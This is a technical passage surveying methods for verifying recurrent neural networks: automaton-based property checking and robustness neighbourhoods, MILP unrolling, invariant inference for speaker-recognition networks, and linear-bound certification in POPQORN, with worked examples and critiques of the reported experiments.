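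Many recurrent networks predict probabilities for the next symbol rather than answering yes or no. For these networks, *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) adapts $L^*$ to learn an automaton with probabilities on its transitions. A network's probabilities are almost never equal after two different prefixes, so the algorithm treats them as equal when they differ by less than a set tolerance. Benoît Barbot and colleagues instead learn a context-free grammar, which can describe nesting to any depth.

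All these surrogates require a network that reads symbols from a finite alphabet. Speech and handwriting are represented as numbers, and rounding them into symbols gives an alphabet too large for $L^*$, which has to make queries for every letter in every state. Khmelnitsky and colleagues suggest register automata, which can store and compare values from an infinite domain, but leave this to future work.

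## Certifying robustness to changed or inserted symbols

PDV can also check whether a network keeps its answer when a few symbols of the input change. The loop stays the same, but the specification is now an automaton that describes the altered inputs. The first preprint, *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), does not include this application, which Khmelnitsky and colleagues added the following year.

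Suppose the network accepts every word in a regular set $L$, which may contain just one word. The $r$-neighbourhood $N_r(L)$ contains every word within distance $r$ of some word in $L$, and the network is robust if it accepts all of them. To check this, PDV uses the flipped network, which accepts whatever the original rejects. The requirement becomes

$$\overline{L(R)} \subseteq \overline{N_r(L)}$$

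where the bar means "all other words". Everything the network rejects must therefore lie outside the neighbourhood. If the network is supposed to reject $L$ and its surroundings, PDV leaves the network as it is and checks $L(R) \subseteq \overline{N_r(L)}$.

### The neighbourhood of a three-letter word

For the word `aba` over the letters `a` and `b`, with Hamming distance and $r = 1$, the neighbourhood has four words: `aba`, `bba`, `aaa` and `abb`. An automaton that accepts exactly these words must track how many letters it has read and how many of them differ from `aba`.

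| Letters read | Changes so far | If the next letter is `a` | If the next letter is `b` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 read, 0 changes | 1 read, 1 change |
| 1 | 0 | 2 read, 1 change | 2 read, 0 changes |
| 1 | 1 | fail | 2 read, 1 change |
| 2 | 0 | accept | accept |
| 2 | 1 | accept | fail |

The accepting state and the failing state bring the total to seven. Any letter read in the accepting state leads to the failing state, because the word is then too long, and no letter leads out of the failing state. The word `abb` uses its one allowed change on the last letter and is accepted, while `bbb` fails at the last letter because it already used its change on the first. Swapping the accepting and non-accepting states gives the specification for PDV, which allows every word except the four that this automaton accepts.

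Levenshtein distance needs two more kinds of move. An insertion reads an input letter without advancing through `aba`, and a deletion advances through `aba` without reading a letter. Different edits can now produce the same input, so the automaton must track several states at once, and a standard construction turns it into a deterministic one. The neighbourhood grows to twelve words by gaining three deletions (`ba`, `aa`, `ab`) and five insertions (`aaba`, `baba`, `abba`, `abaa`, `abab`). In 2002, Klaus Schulz and Stoyan Mihov published an efficient way to build such automata for single words.

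The same idea works for any regular set. The construction uses $r+1$ copies of the automaton for $L$, numbered from 0 to $r$, and the copy number records how many edits have happened so far. When a letter is substituted, the run moves to the next copy along a transition for a different letter. The combined automaton has finitely many states, so the neighbourhood is regular too. Users can choose a different distance, even one that is infinite for changes they want to exclude, but they then have to check that the neighbourhood is still regular.

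These automata are small compared with the sets they describe. For a word of 50 letters over a two-letter alphabet and $r = 5$, the Hamming neighbourhood contains

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{50}{k} = 2{,}369{,}936$$

words, including the original, but the automaton needs at most 292 states. PDV can therefore compare its hypothesis with the whole neighbourhood exactly, without listing the words. The comparison between the hypothesis and the network is still statistical.

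### What the error probability refers to

Khmelnitsky and colleagues call a network ε-adversarially robust, with respect to $L$ and $r$, if

$$\Pr\big(N_r(L) \setminus L(R)\big) < \varepsilon$$

The words in $N_r(L) \setminus L(R)$ are the adversarial examples, which are close to $L$ but rejected by the network. The probability is the one PDV uses elsewhere, over words of every length. By the paper's lemma, if PDV reports no counterexample, the network is ε-adversarially robust with confidence at least 1−γ.

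For long words, this definition places no restriction on the network. There are $2^{50}$ words of 50 letters over a two-letter alphabet. Even a sampler that drew only words of this length, all equally likely, would pick one in the neighbourhood above with a probability of about 0.000000002. Because this is far below ε = 0.01, every network satisfies the definition, including one that accepts the original word and rejects every other word in the neighbourhood. The paper does not make this calculation, but it follows from the definition.

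A word's length alone can make the Hamming version of the definition hold automatically. Whatever stopping probability the sampler uses, at most 0.73% of its draws have exactly 50 letters, and the maximum is lower for longer words. Substitutions do not change the length, so at ε = 0.01 the definition holds around any single word of 50 letters or more, for every alphabet and every $r$. The definition can fail for short words. If the sampler stops with probability 0.1 at each step, the three altered versions of `aba` have a combined probability of 2.7%, so a network that rejects all three is not robust at ε = 0.01.

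One repair is to draw words uniformly from the neighbourhood, so that ε limits the share of neighbours the network misclassifies. This does constrain the network, but only weakly. For the 50-letter word, ε = 0.01 still permits up to 23,699 adversarial words. Only 20,875 words differ from the original in one, two or three letters, so a network could misclassify all of them and still count as robust at $r = 5$. Uniform sampling mostly draws words with exactly five changes, which make up 89% of the neighbourhood. If one or two errors are more likely in practice than five, it would make more sense to draw the number of changes first and then their positions.

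Sampling may be unnecessary for small radii. At ε = γ = 0.01, the basic statistical check draws 26,492 strings, while the 50-letter word has only 20,876 words within distance 3, counting itself. Running the network on all of them takes less work and gives a proof for the network as computed. The count rises to 251,176 at distance 4, and a 500-letter word has 125,251 words within distance 2. Khmelnitsky and colleagues correctly note that neighbourhoods can be too large to explore exhaustively, but this depends heavily on the radius $r$, and their experiments include radii as small as 1.

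### What the surrogate automaton adds

The paper explains how the two sampling methods in its robustness experiments drew words from the neighbourhood, but it does not state which words PDV drew when comparing its hypothesis with the network. The lemma requires PDV to draw from the distribution over all words. If it did, it would almost never run the network on a neighbour of a long word during this comparison. A "robust" answer would then depend on the assumption that an automaton that agrees with the network on ordinary random strings also agrees with it near the word in question. This assumption may well be true, but the guarantee does not cover it.

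If PDV drew from the neighbourhood instead, its final test would be the same as plain sampling and would give the same guarantee for the same number of draws. By then, the exact check has established that the hypothesis contains no adversarial word. The hypothesis and the flipped network can therefore disagree on a sampled neighbour only if the original network misclassifies it, which is what plain sampling checks for.

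The surrogate can find adversarial words that sampling would miss. Suppose a network that monitors a communication protocol forgets the last message after four meaningless symbols in a row. If one of the alphabet's five symbols is meaningless, such a run starts at any given position of a random string with probability 1/625, so the fault should show up in fairly short strings. $L^*$ could then include the fault in its hypothesis, and the exact check could find a place in a 400-symbol word where four insertions trigger it. $L^*$ would be much less likely to learn a fault that appears only in long words or only near one particular word.

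### Experiments on four languages

Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained LSTMs on two simple languages as a sanity check, and on two automata that Franz Mayr and Sergio Yovine had used before. One automaton models the alternating-bit protocol, a method for sending messages over an unreliable connection in which a one-bit label on each message and acknowledgement reveals repeats. The other, the e-commerce automaton, models the use of a shopping website. Both automata have an added letter, dummy, that leaves every state unchanged.

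| Language | Words it accepts | Allowed change |
|---|---|---|
| Modulo-2 | `a`s and `b`s, even length | Substitute letters |
| `c(a+b)*c` | `a`s and `b`s between two `c`s | Substitute letters, staying within the language |
| Alternating-bit protocol | Valid orders of messages and acknowledgements | Insert dummies |
| E-commerce | Valid orders of actions on the website | Insert dummies |

They sampled 100 accepted and 100 rejected words from the test set and checked the neighbourhood of each word for $r$ from 1 to 5, with ε = γ = 0.01. They report that word lengths were normally distributed between 50 and 500, but their discussion of the results also mentions words shorter than 30 letters.

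The experiments compared PDV with two sampling methods. One altered the original word at random, up to the allowed distance. The other, NAG-SMC, first built the neighbourhood automaton, then drew words from it using Bernardi and Giménez's algorithm, which makes all accepted words of a given length equally likely. All three methods classified every network as robust.

On the two simple languages, PDV took 15.70 seconds on average, random alteration 24.04 and NAG-SMC 32.5. The sampling methods were faster on words under 30 letters but took more than a minute on long ones. On the protocol and the e-commerce automaton, PDV usually took 10 to 20 seconds regardless of word length, while the sampling methods' times grew linearly with length. NAG-SMC was usually slower than random alteration on words over 300 letters, because building the automaton and sampling from it are slow.

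Khmelnitsky and colleagues conclude that combining a symbolic check with sampling is clearly more efficient than sampling alone. The running times do not establish this, because the sample sizes again differed. By the formulas in the paper, PDV's first test used about 530 strings, while the sampling methods used 26,492 and could have stopped after about 461 with the same guarantee. If running time is proportional to the number of draws, stopping there would have cut random alteration's time from 24 seconds to less than half a second, far below PDV's average.

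They also attribute the slowdown on long words to the size of the neighbourhood, which sampling can cover only when words are short. However, the number of draws in a statistical test depends on ε and γ, not on the neighbourhood's size. A simpler explanation is that an LSTM takes one step per letter, so each draw takes longer on a longer word. This would also account for the linear growth.

The larger samples did support a stronger conclusion. If 26,492 uniform draws from the 50-letter word's neighbourhood are all classified correctly, then with 99% confidence the network misclassifies at most about 412 of the 2,369,936 words, far fewer than the nominal guarantee allows. But the sample would include a word with exactly one change only about half the time, so a network that misclassified all 50 of those words and no others would pass more often than not.

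### Networks that were already accurate

All four networks reached 100% accuracy, and in all four languages the correct answer is the same throughout the neighbourhood. The modulo-2 network only has to count letters, and substituting letters does not change the count. The distance for `c(a+b)*c` excludes any change that takes a word out of the language, and the automata are designed so that the dummy letter has no effect. A network that has learned its language exactly is therefore robust at every radius.

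Half of the test on `c(a+b)*c` is even easier. The distance used for this language is finite only between two words in the language, so a word outside it has no neighbours other than itself. For the 100 test words outside the language, the robustness check only tests whether the network classifies the original word correctly, which its test accuracy had already measured.

The experiments show that all three methods finish within minutes on words of several hundred letters when they find no adversarial word. Because none turned up, the experiments do not measure how often each method would miss one. A perfect test score does not prove that there were none, since the email network of Weiss and colleagues also had a perfect score and still accepted addresses without an @ sign. A more informative experiment would use networks with planted faults and neighbourhoods small enough to enumerate, so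 that the right answer is known. The closest existing evidence comes from less accurate networks, where PDV reported "property satisfied" in at least nine cases that contained a violation.

By contrast, *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tested several widely used recurrent networks on altered strings from the Tomita grammars, a standard set of small regular languages over 0 and 1, and found that only a few of the models remained robust. The difficulty of learning a grammar robustly also varied with the grammar's complexity. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different languages and distance measures, but the 2018 result leaves weaker grounds for treating four robust networks as typical.

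The Tomita grammars also pose a problem that the four languages above do not, because a small change to a string can change the correct answer. One grammar accepts only strings of 1s, so replacing a single 1 with a 0 makes the string invalid. Wang and colleagues therefore use a finite automaton to decide whether an altered string counts as an adversarial example. When the correct automaton is unknown, they propose extracting one from a recurrent network for which extraction gives fairly stable results. The extracted automaton may inherit the network's mistakes.

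Khmelnitsky and colleagues' definition would give the wrong answer in such cases. Under the rule that forbids two `b`s in a row, a correct network accepts `aba` and `aaa` but rejects `bba` and `abb`, so the definition would count two correct rejections as adversarial examples. PDV could handle this with a different specification that requires the network to accept only neighbours that the rule allows. The set of these neighbours is regular because it is the intersection of two regular sets.

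For inputs from an infinite alphabet, such as sensor readings, *Extracting Robust Register Automata from Neural Networks over Data Sequences* (2025) replaces finite automata with deterministic register automata. Key questions about these automata remain decidable, so an algorithm can check the extracted automaton for robustness. Applying the result to the network requires evidence that the network and the automaton agree near the input being checked.

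## Replacing unrolling with invariants in a speaker-recognition network

Surrogate automata need a finite input alphabet. When the inputs are numbers, such as audio features or a pendulum's angle, a verifier can instead use the network's weights to reason about every input in a range. The direct method is to unroll the network to the required length and pass the result to an exact solver. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues did this for ReLU networks that control a machine, using a tool called RNSVerify, in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2019). The unrolled problem grows quickly with the number of steps. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) avoids unrolling by proving a bound on the network's memory that holds at every step, so only one copy of the network needs to be checked.

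### One ReLU as four inequalities

RNSVerify translates the network into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a list of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. A solver either finds values that satisfy all the inequalities or establishes that none exist. The weighted sums in a network are already linear, which leaves only the ReLUs to encode. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, encode $y = \max(0, z)$ with one binary variable δ and a large constant $M$:

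$$y \ge z, \qquad y \le z + M\delta, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad y \le M(1-\delta)$$

If δ = 0, the first two inequalities force $y = z$, and the third then requires $z \ge 0$. If δ = 1, the last two force $y = 0$, and the first requires $z \le 0$.

The constant $M$ has to be large enough. If $z$ can reach 3 but $M$ is 1, no value of $y$ satisfies the inequalities at $z = 3$. The solver then excludes inputs that the network can receive, and it may miss a violation.

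A constant that is too large is safe, but according to *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019), it can severely slow the solver. Solvers usually start by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, because this relaxed problem is easy to solve and gives a first bound on the answer. Suppose $z$ lies between −1 and 1 and $M = 100$. At $z = 0$ and δ = 0.5, the relaxed problem allows $y$ to be as high as 50, although its true value is 0. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) replaces $M$ with the known lower and upper limits of $z$, which restricts $y$ to at most 0.5 at the same point.

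Rounding is a separate risk. Lomuscio and Maganti warn that a floating-point solver may report an output as unreachable when the network can produce it. They allow slack between layers, up to a total of $10^{-6}$, or $10^{-4}$ when the network's inputs are binary. This makes a missed violation less likely but does not rule it out.

### Unrolling a controller

Akintunde and colleagues verify a loop in which the network observes its environment, acts, and observes the result. The environment's dynamics must be expressible as linear constraints, so the tool replaces nonlinear physics with a piecewise linear approximation. A user can check whether a condition holds after $k$ steps, or whether one condition holds until another becomes true within $k$ steps. The solver searches for a run that violates the property, and any solution it finds is a complete trace of states and actions.

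The test case was a network with 16 recurrent units that pushes a pendulum left or right with a fixed force. The pendulum starts between upright and π/64 radians to the right, and may already be moving further right. The property was that after $n$ steps the pendulum leans no more than ε to the left. With $n = 3$ and ε = π/70, or about 0.045, the solver found a violation in which the pendulum starts upright and at rest, the network pushes left three times, and the final angle is −0.046.

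The network was unrolled in two ways. "Input on Start" multiplies every observation by the input weights at the beginning and carries the resulting 16 numbers per observation forward until the network needs them. "Input on Demand" carries the original angle and angular velocity forward instead.

| Steps | Variables, Input on Start | Variables, Input on Demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 | 273 |
| 2 | 736 | 620 |
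| 4 | 2,494 | 1,590 |
| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 |

The counts grow faster than the number of steps because the program adds a new unrolled network for each action. The third action depends on three observations, so it gets its own three-step network in addition to the existing one-step and two-step networks. After $n$ actions there are $1 + 2 + \dots + n$ copies of the recurrent layer, and the observations held in each network for later steps add more variables. The published counts fit a cubic formula exactly. At that rate, 20 steps would need about 33,500 variables with Input on Demand and 115,000 with Input on Start.

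At eight steps, Input on Start took between 240 and 693 seconds, depending on ε, and Input on Demand took about 0.7 seconds. The time does not depend on size alone, since one seven-step query took Input on Demand 32 seconds.

RNSVerify is sound and complete for ReLU networks over a fixed number of steps, assuming exact arithmetic. Its proofs apply to the approximated pendulum, so a claim about the real pendulum also needs a bound on the approximation error.

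### One step instead of many

Jacoby and colleagues keep a single copy of the network and cut the recurrent connection. The stored value becomes an ordinary input $m$, and a second new input, $t$, gives the time step. They call this the snapshot network. It is of little use on its own because $m$ could take any value, so the method adds an inductive invariant, a constraint on $m$ that holds at the first step and, whenever it holds at one step, also holds at the next.

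Their running example has one recurrent unit:

$$h_t = \max(0,\ h_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0, \qquad -3 \le x_t \le 3$$

The property to verify is that $h_t$ stays below 16 for five steps. We write $m$ for the value stored before step $t$ and guess the invariant $m \le 3(t-1)$.

1. Base case: at $t = 1$ the stored value is 0 and the bound is 0, so the guess holds.
2. Inductive step: if $m \le 3(t-1)$, the new value is at most $3(t-1) + 3 = 3t$, which is the bound for the next step. The solver confirms this by searching for values of $m$, $x$ and $t$ that satisfy the assumption and break the conclusion, and finding none.
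3. Final query: for $t$ from 1 to 5, the stored value is at most 12 and the input at most 3. The output is at most 15 and cannot reach 16.

The solver handles the second and third steps as questions about a feedforward network. Each question involves one copy of the network, however long the sequence is.

A guessed invariant can be false, or it can be true but too weak to prove the property. With a slope of 2, the inductive step fails because the unit can go from 0 to 3 in the first step and the bound allows only 2. With a slope of 4, the inductive step succeeds, since $4(t-1) + 3$ is below $4t$, but the invariant is too weak. The final query allows a stored value of 16 at the fifth step and an output of 19, so the solver reports a possible violation, although the real network can store at most 12 by then.

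### When no straight line is good enough

A bound can also be true without being inductive. In an appendix, Jacoby and colleagues add a second layer whose single unit sums the outputs of the first. The first unit's output is at most $3t$, so the second unit's output is at most $3 + 6 + 9 + 12 + 15 = 45$ after five steps, and the property to verify is that this output stays below 60. They propose the bound $9(t-1)$ for the second unit's stored value and justify it by adding up the steps.

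This bound is true for all five steps, but it fails the one-step check. At $t = 4$ it allows a stored value of 27, and the first unit can add 12, which gives 39 and exceeds the next step's bound of 36. The real network stores at most 18 at that point, but the inductive step uses only the bounds. The smallest slope that works up to the fifth step is 12. The final query then allows an output of $48 + 15 = 63$, so no bound of this form can prove the property, even though it is true.

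Bounds that grow linearly with time are also loose when the network's memory fades. If the recurrent weight in the one-unit example is halved, so that $h_t = \max(0,\ 0.5h_{t-1} + x_t)$, the output stays below 6 at any length. The slope must still be at least 3 for the bound to hold after the first step, so at step 20 the bound allows a stored value of 57 and an output of 31.5. The constant bound $m \le 6$ would be much tighter at that step. It is inductive because $0.5 \times 6 + 3 = 6$, and it proves that the output never exceeds 6. The method cannot find it because the search covers only bounds of the form $\alpha(t-1)$.

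### Searching for the slopes

For a single unit, the method finds the slope by binary search. Suppose the search for the first example starts with the range −100 to 100. A slope of 0 fails the inductive step, so the search moves up. Slopes of 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 are all inductive but too weak to prove the property, so the search moves down each time. A slope of 3.125 is inductive and limits the output to 15.5, which proves the property. If the range becomes very narrow without a proof, the search stops and the result is inconclusive.

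A layer with several units is harder to handle because the units' bounds depend on each other. Suppose two units with stored values $a$ and $b$ compute $\max(0,\ a + b - x)$ and $\max(0,\ -a + b + x)$ for inputs between −3 and 3. With slopes of 8 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, the first unit passes the inductive step, but the second can immediately rise to 3, above its bound of 0. Raising the second unit's slope to 3 fixes this but makes the first unit fail, because the assumed bounds now allow it to reach $3 + 8(t-1) + 3(t-1)$, which is 25 at $t = 3$ and exceeds its limit of 24.

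Jacoby and colleagues therefore choose all the slopes in a layer together by solving another MILP, designed to keep the gaps between upper and lower bounds small. This MILP includes constraints for every time step, so it grows with the sequence length, but it covers only one layer. If the resulting bounds are too weak for the final query, the tool requires slightly tighter ones and solves the MILP again.

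The tool, RnnVerify, checks each proposed invariant with Marabou, a verifier for feedforward networks, before using it in a proof. Its soundness therefore does not depend on the search that proposes the invariants.

### Six speaker-recognition networks

Jacoby and colleagues trained six networks to identify which of 20 people is speaking, using a public collection of English recordings. Each network has about 220 neurons, but only two to eight are recurrent. The recurrent neurons form one or two layers, followed by five ordinary layers of 32 neurons each. All use ReLU.

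The researchers picked 25 input vectors at random and repeated each one to form sequences with lengths from 2 to 20 time steps. The input at each step could be perturbed separately within a radius of ρ = 0.01. The property to verify was that the speaker with the second-highest score could not overtake the one with the highest. This gave 2,850 queries.

RnnVerify proved 1,919 of them, or 67%. The median time was 5.4 seconds, the average 49 seconds and the longest 95 minutes. The average conceals large differences between networks:

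| Recurrent units | Proved at 2 steps | At 5 steps | At 10 steps | At 20 steps | All lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 of 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 of 475 |
| 2 + 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 | 336 |
| 4 + 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 329 |
| 4 + 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 240 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 64 |

The two networks with two units per layer account for half of the proofs. The success rate was 51% on the other four, and 13% on the network with eight units in one layer, which had already dropped to five proofs out of 25 at three steps. The width of the recurrent layer therefore limits the method more than the length of the sequence does. This fits how the bounds work, since each unit's bound must allow for the worst values of all the other units in its layer at once.

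The other 931 queries are inconclusive. Jacoby and colleagues suspect that the invariants are too loose at longer lengths, because the bounds keep growing while the neurons' values usually change little. The one-unit example had the same fading-memory problem.

The proofs also don't establish full robustness, because each query compares the top speaker with only one of the other 19, and a third speaker could still overtake both. Proving full robustness would take up to 19 queries per input. The inputs also stay constant over time, unlike speech. A few results were irregular, with more proofs at a longer length than at a shorter one, which the researchers traced to numerical instability in the solvers.

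### How RnnVerify compares with unrolling

Jacoby and colleagues compared RnnVerify with RNSVerify on a seventh, smaller network, because RNSVerify could not handle the six larger ones. Both tools proved every query, but RNSVerify's running time rose much faster with the number of steps. At 180 steps, RnnVerify needed 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours.

This is strong evidence that a suitable invariant saves a great deal of time, but it does not show how the tools compare when RnnVerify finds no suitable invariant. In that case RnnVerify gives no answer, whereas unrolling would eventually prove or disprove the property. RnnVerify is sound but incomplete, even at a fixed length. Neither tool handles LSTMs, and Jacoby and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

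Exact verification of the six larger networks may have been more feasible than the comparison suggests. The property concerns only the scores at the last step, so an unrolled version needs the five ordinary layers only once. At 20 steps, the widest network would have $8 \times 20 + 5 \times 32 = 320$ ReLUs. Lomuscio and Maganti reported handling more than 500 in feedforward networks. The speaker networks could well be harder to verify because they have 40 inputs per step, but comparing RnnVerify with an efficient exact encoding would have been a more demanding test.

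### Later exact methods

*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) removes the repeated unrolling from the exact method. Its program represents the hidden state after each step as a set of variables, and the next step refers to those variables instead of rebuilding the whole history. The number of variables therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the method remains complete for ReLU networks over a fixed length.

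Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, add a quick calculation of each neuron's range before the exact solver starts. If a ReLU's input can never be negative, the ReLU has no effect and needs no binary variable. They timed all three versions on a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units that lands a simulated spacecraft in wind. The property limited the spacecraft's angle after a given number of steps, and the time ranges below cover three different limits.

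| Steps | RNSVerify | Hosseini and Lomuscio | With ranges calculated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 s | 6–7 s | 0.1 s or less |
| 3 | 414–440 s | 26–29 s | 0.2–15 s |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 s | 78–84 s | 50–56 s |
| 10 | over 10,000 s | 1,392–2,241 s | 396–553 s |

At five steps, sharing the hidden state makes the method about 100 times faster than RNSVerify. Calculating the ranges first adds a much smaller speedup. Hosseini and colleagues' timings show a factor between 1.3 and 4 from four steps onwards, although they describe the gain as about an order of magnitude at longer lengths.

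They also use invariants to prove properties with no time limit, a problem that is undecidable in general. Their invariant is a set of joint states of the network and its surroundings, rather than a line for each unit. One search starts from the initial states and adds every state reachable in one more step, until a step adds nothing new. The other starts from all conceivable states and applies the system's update repeatedly, until every remaining state is safe. Either search can run out of steps or time without an answer.

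On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the method proved that a network with two layers of 16 units keeps the pole within each of four angle limits forever. Each proof took less than 12 seconds. For a network with a single layer of 16 units, it found violations within three seconds. For a single layer of 32 units, it proved the tightest limit in 41 seconds but timed out on two of the looser ones. Proving the tightest limit also proves the looser ones, so the timeouts came from the search and not from the network's behaviour. As with RNSVerify, the proofs apply to a piecewise linear approximation of the physics.

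These successors deal with controllers, and Hosseini and colleagues did not run their method on the speaker-recognition networks, so the 931 queries remain open. Marzari and Marchesini still consider precise invariants for nonlinear networks hard to compute and the results often too conservative.

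## Certifying a classifier with linear bounds

RNSVerify and RnnVerify both require ReLU networks, which excludes LSTMs. Linear relaxation gives up completeness but can also handle tanh and sigmoid. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) used it to certify recurrent classifiers in *POPQORN* (Propagated-output Quantified Robustness for RNNs), which covers simple RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs. They describe it as the first method to give guaranteed robustness bounds for recurrent networks. Akintunde and colleagues published their exact method for ReLU controllers the same year, so the claim to be first is safest for classifiers and gated networks.

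POPQORN takes a trained network and one input sequence, and returns a certified radius that applies to each frame (the input at one time step).

### Why boxes grow

The cheapest way to bound a recurrent network is to keep an interval for each hidden unit and update the intervals at every step. Consider a state with two units and an update that rotates it by 45 degrees:

$$h_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} h_{t-1}$$

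Suppose both units start between −1 and 1, so the possible states fill a square. One step rotates the square by 45 degrees. Its size does not change, but the smallest intervals that contain it now run from −1.41 to 1.41. The next step rotates this larger box, including corners that no real state can reach, and the new intervals run from −2 to 2. The width grows by a factor of √2 at every step. After ten steps the state has turned through 450 degrees, or one and a quarter turns, so the true set is the original square again, but the box is 32 times as wide.

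Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) gives the growth factor for a rotation by angle θ as $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$, which is largest at 45 degrees. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) shows that intervals also grow exponentially from layer to layer in neural networks, even when each layer preserves distances.

Boxes can also grow while the true set shrinks, because interval arithmetic depends on the absolute values of the weights and so loses any cancellation between positive and negative weights. According to *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022), the matrix of absolute values therefore determines whether the intervals diverge. If the update above also shrinks the state by a fifth, then after ten steps the true set is about a tenth of its original width, but the box is 3.4 times its original width. In a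 tanh network the intervals stay between −1 and 1, but an interval covering that whole range gives no information about the unit.

The verifier can avoid this problem by combining the steps before it draws the box. The ten rotations multiply out to a single 90-degree rotation, and the box around the rotated square is exact. A real network has an activation function between the matrix multiplications, so the verifier has to replace the activations with something linear before it can multiply the steps together.

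### Two lines for each activation

POPQORN extends CROWN, a method for feedforward networks that Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced a year earlier in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). For each unit, CROWN needs a range $[l, u]$ that contains every possible input to the unit's activation function. It then picks one line that stays above the function over this range and another that stays below.

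A ReLU whose range lies entirely on one side of zero is already linear. If the range includes both signs, the upper line joins the function's values at the two ends:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l)$$

The lower line can be $az$ for any slope $a$ from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues set $a = 1$ if $u \ge |l|$ and $a = 0$ otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the function.

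For tanh and sigmoid, the choice of bounding lines depends on curvature. Both functions bend downwards for positive inputs, so over a positive range any tangent lies above the curve and the line joining the two ends lies below it. Over a negative range, the tangent lies below the curve and the joining line lies above it. If the range includes zero, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it at a point to the right of zero, which a short binary search finds. The lower line starts at the right end and touches the curve at a point to the left of zero, found the same way.

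The lines fit less closely as the input range widens. For tanh between −1 and 1, the two lines are about 0.11 apart. Between −3 and 3, the gap is about 0.65, roughly a third of the function's output range.

### From the output back to the inputs

Take a simple RNN that runs for two steps and outputs $y = v \cdot h_2 + d$. Let $z_t = W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b$ be the values that enter the activation functions at step $t$, and suppose their ranges are known. We want a lower bound on $y$ that is linear in the inputs.

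Each unit of $h_2$ contributes its weight in $v$ times $\sigma(z)$. If the weight is positive, the contribution is smallest when $\sigma(z)$ is small, so the lower line gives a valid bound. If the weight is negative, the upper line does. Let $\alpha_2$ and $\beta_2$ hold the slopes and intercepts of the chosen lines, and let $g_2 = v \odot \alpha_2$. Then

$$y \ge g_2 z_2 + v \cdot \beta_2 + d = g_2 W_h h_1 + g_2 W_x x_2 + g_2 b + v\cdot\beta_2 + d$$

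The activation at the second step has disappeared, and $h_1$ now appears with coefficients $c_1 = g_2 W_h$, just as $h_2$ appeared with coefficients $v$. The verifier chooses lines again by the signs in $c_1$, sets $g_1 = c_1 \odot \alpha_1$ and substitutes the definition of $z_1$. With $c_2 = v$, the result is

$$y \ge g_1 W_h h_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{2}\left(g_t W_x x_t + g_t b + c_t \cdot \beta_t\right) + d$$

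Only the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ still vary. For longer sequences, we repeat the same substitution once per step. Choosing the opposite lines gives an upper bound on $y$.

The last task is to find the worst input. Hölder's inequality limits how far a linear function can change:

$$|k \cdot \Delta x| \le \|k\|_q\, \|\Delta x\|_p, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1$$

Here $p$ determines how the perturbation is measured. Suppose a frame has two numbers, with coefficients 0.3 and −0.4. If each number may change by up to ρ ($p = \infty$), the bound falls by at most 0.7ρ, the sum of the absolute coefficients times ρ. If ρ instead limits the Euclidean length of the change ($p = 2$), the bound falls by at most 0.5ρ. If ρ limits the sum of the two absolute changes ($p = 1$), only the largest absolute coefficient matters, and the bound falls by at most 0.4ρ. The verifier subtracts the appropriate amount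 for each frame, without using an optimisation solver.

The ranges come from the same procedure. Those at the first step follow directly from the inputs. For the second step, the verifier treats each entry of $z_2$ as the network's output and substitutes back to the inputs, once for a lower limit and once for an upper one. Each later step needs its own, longer substitution, so the computation grows with the square of the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues give the time complexity for $m$ layers of $n$ neurons as $O(m^2n^3)$. They certified feedforward networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, whereas Reluplex, an exact verifier, could take several hours on a network of 300. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) still describes linear relaxation as the typical substitute for exact verification.

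### A certificate worked by hand

The following network has two hidden units, $r$ and $s$, which start at zero. Its recurrent weights are those of the 45-degree rotation, scaled up by √2:

$$r_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(r_{t-1} - s_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad s_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(r_{t-1} + s_{t-1} + x_t - 1)$$

After two steps, class A scores $r_2 - 0.58$ and class B scores $s_2$. On the input (1, 0), the hidden values are $r_1 = 1$, $s_1 = 0$, $r_2 = 1$ and $s_2 = 0$, so class A wins by $y = r_2 - s_2 - 0.58 = 0.42$. We want to know whether class A still wins when each input can move by up to ρ = 0.1.

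1. At the first step, $r_1$ receives $x_1$, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so $r_1 = x_1$ exactly. The other unit receives $x_1 - 1$, between −0.1 and 0.1. With slope 0 for the lower line, $0 \le s_1 \le 0.5x_1 - 0.45$.
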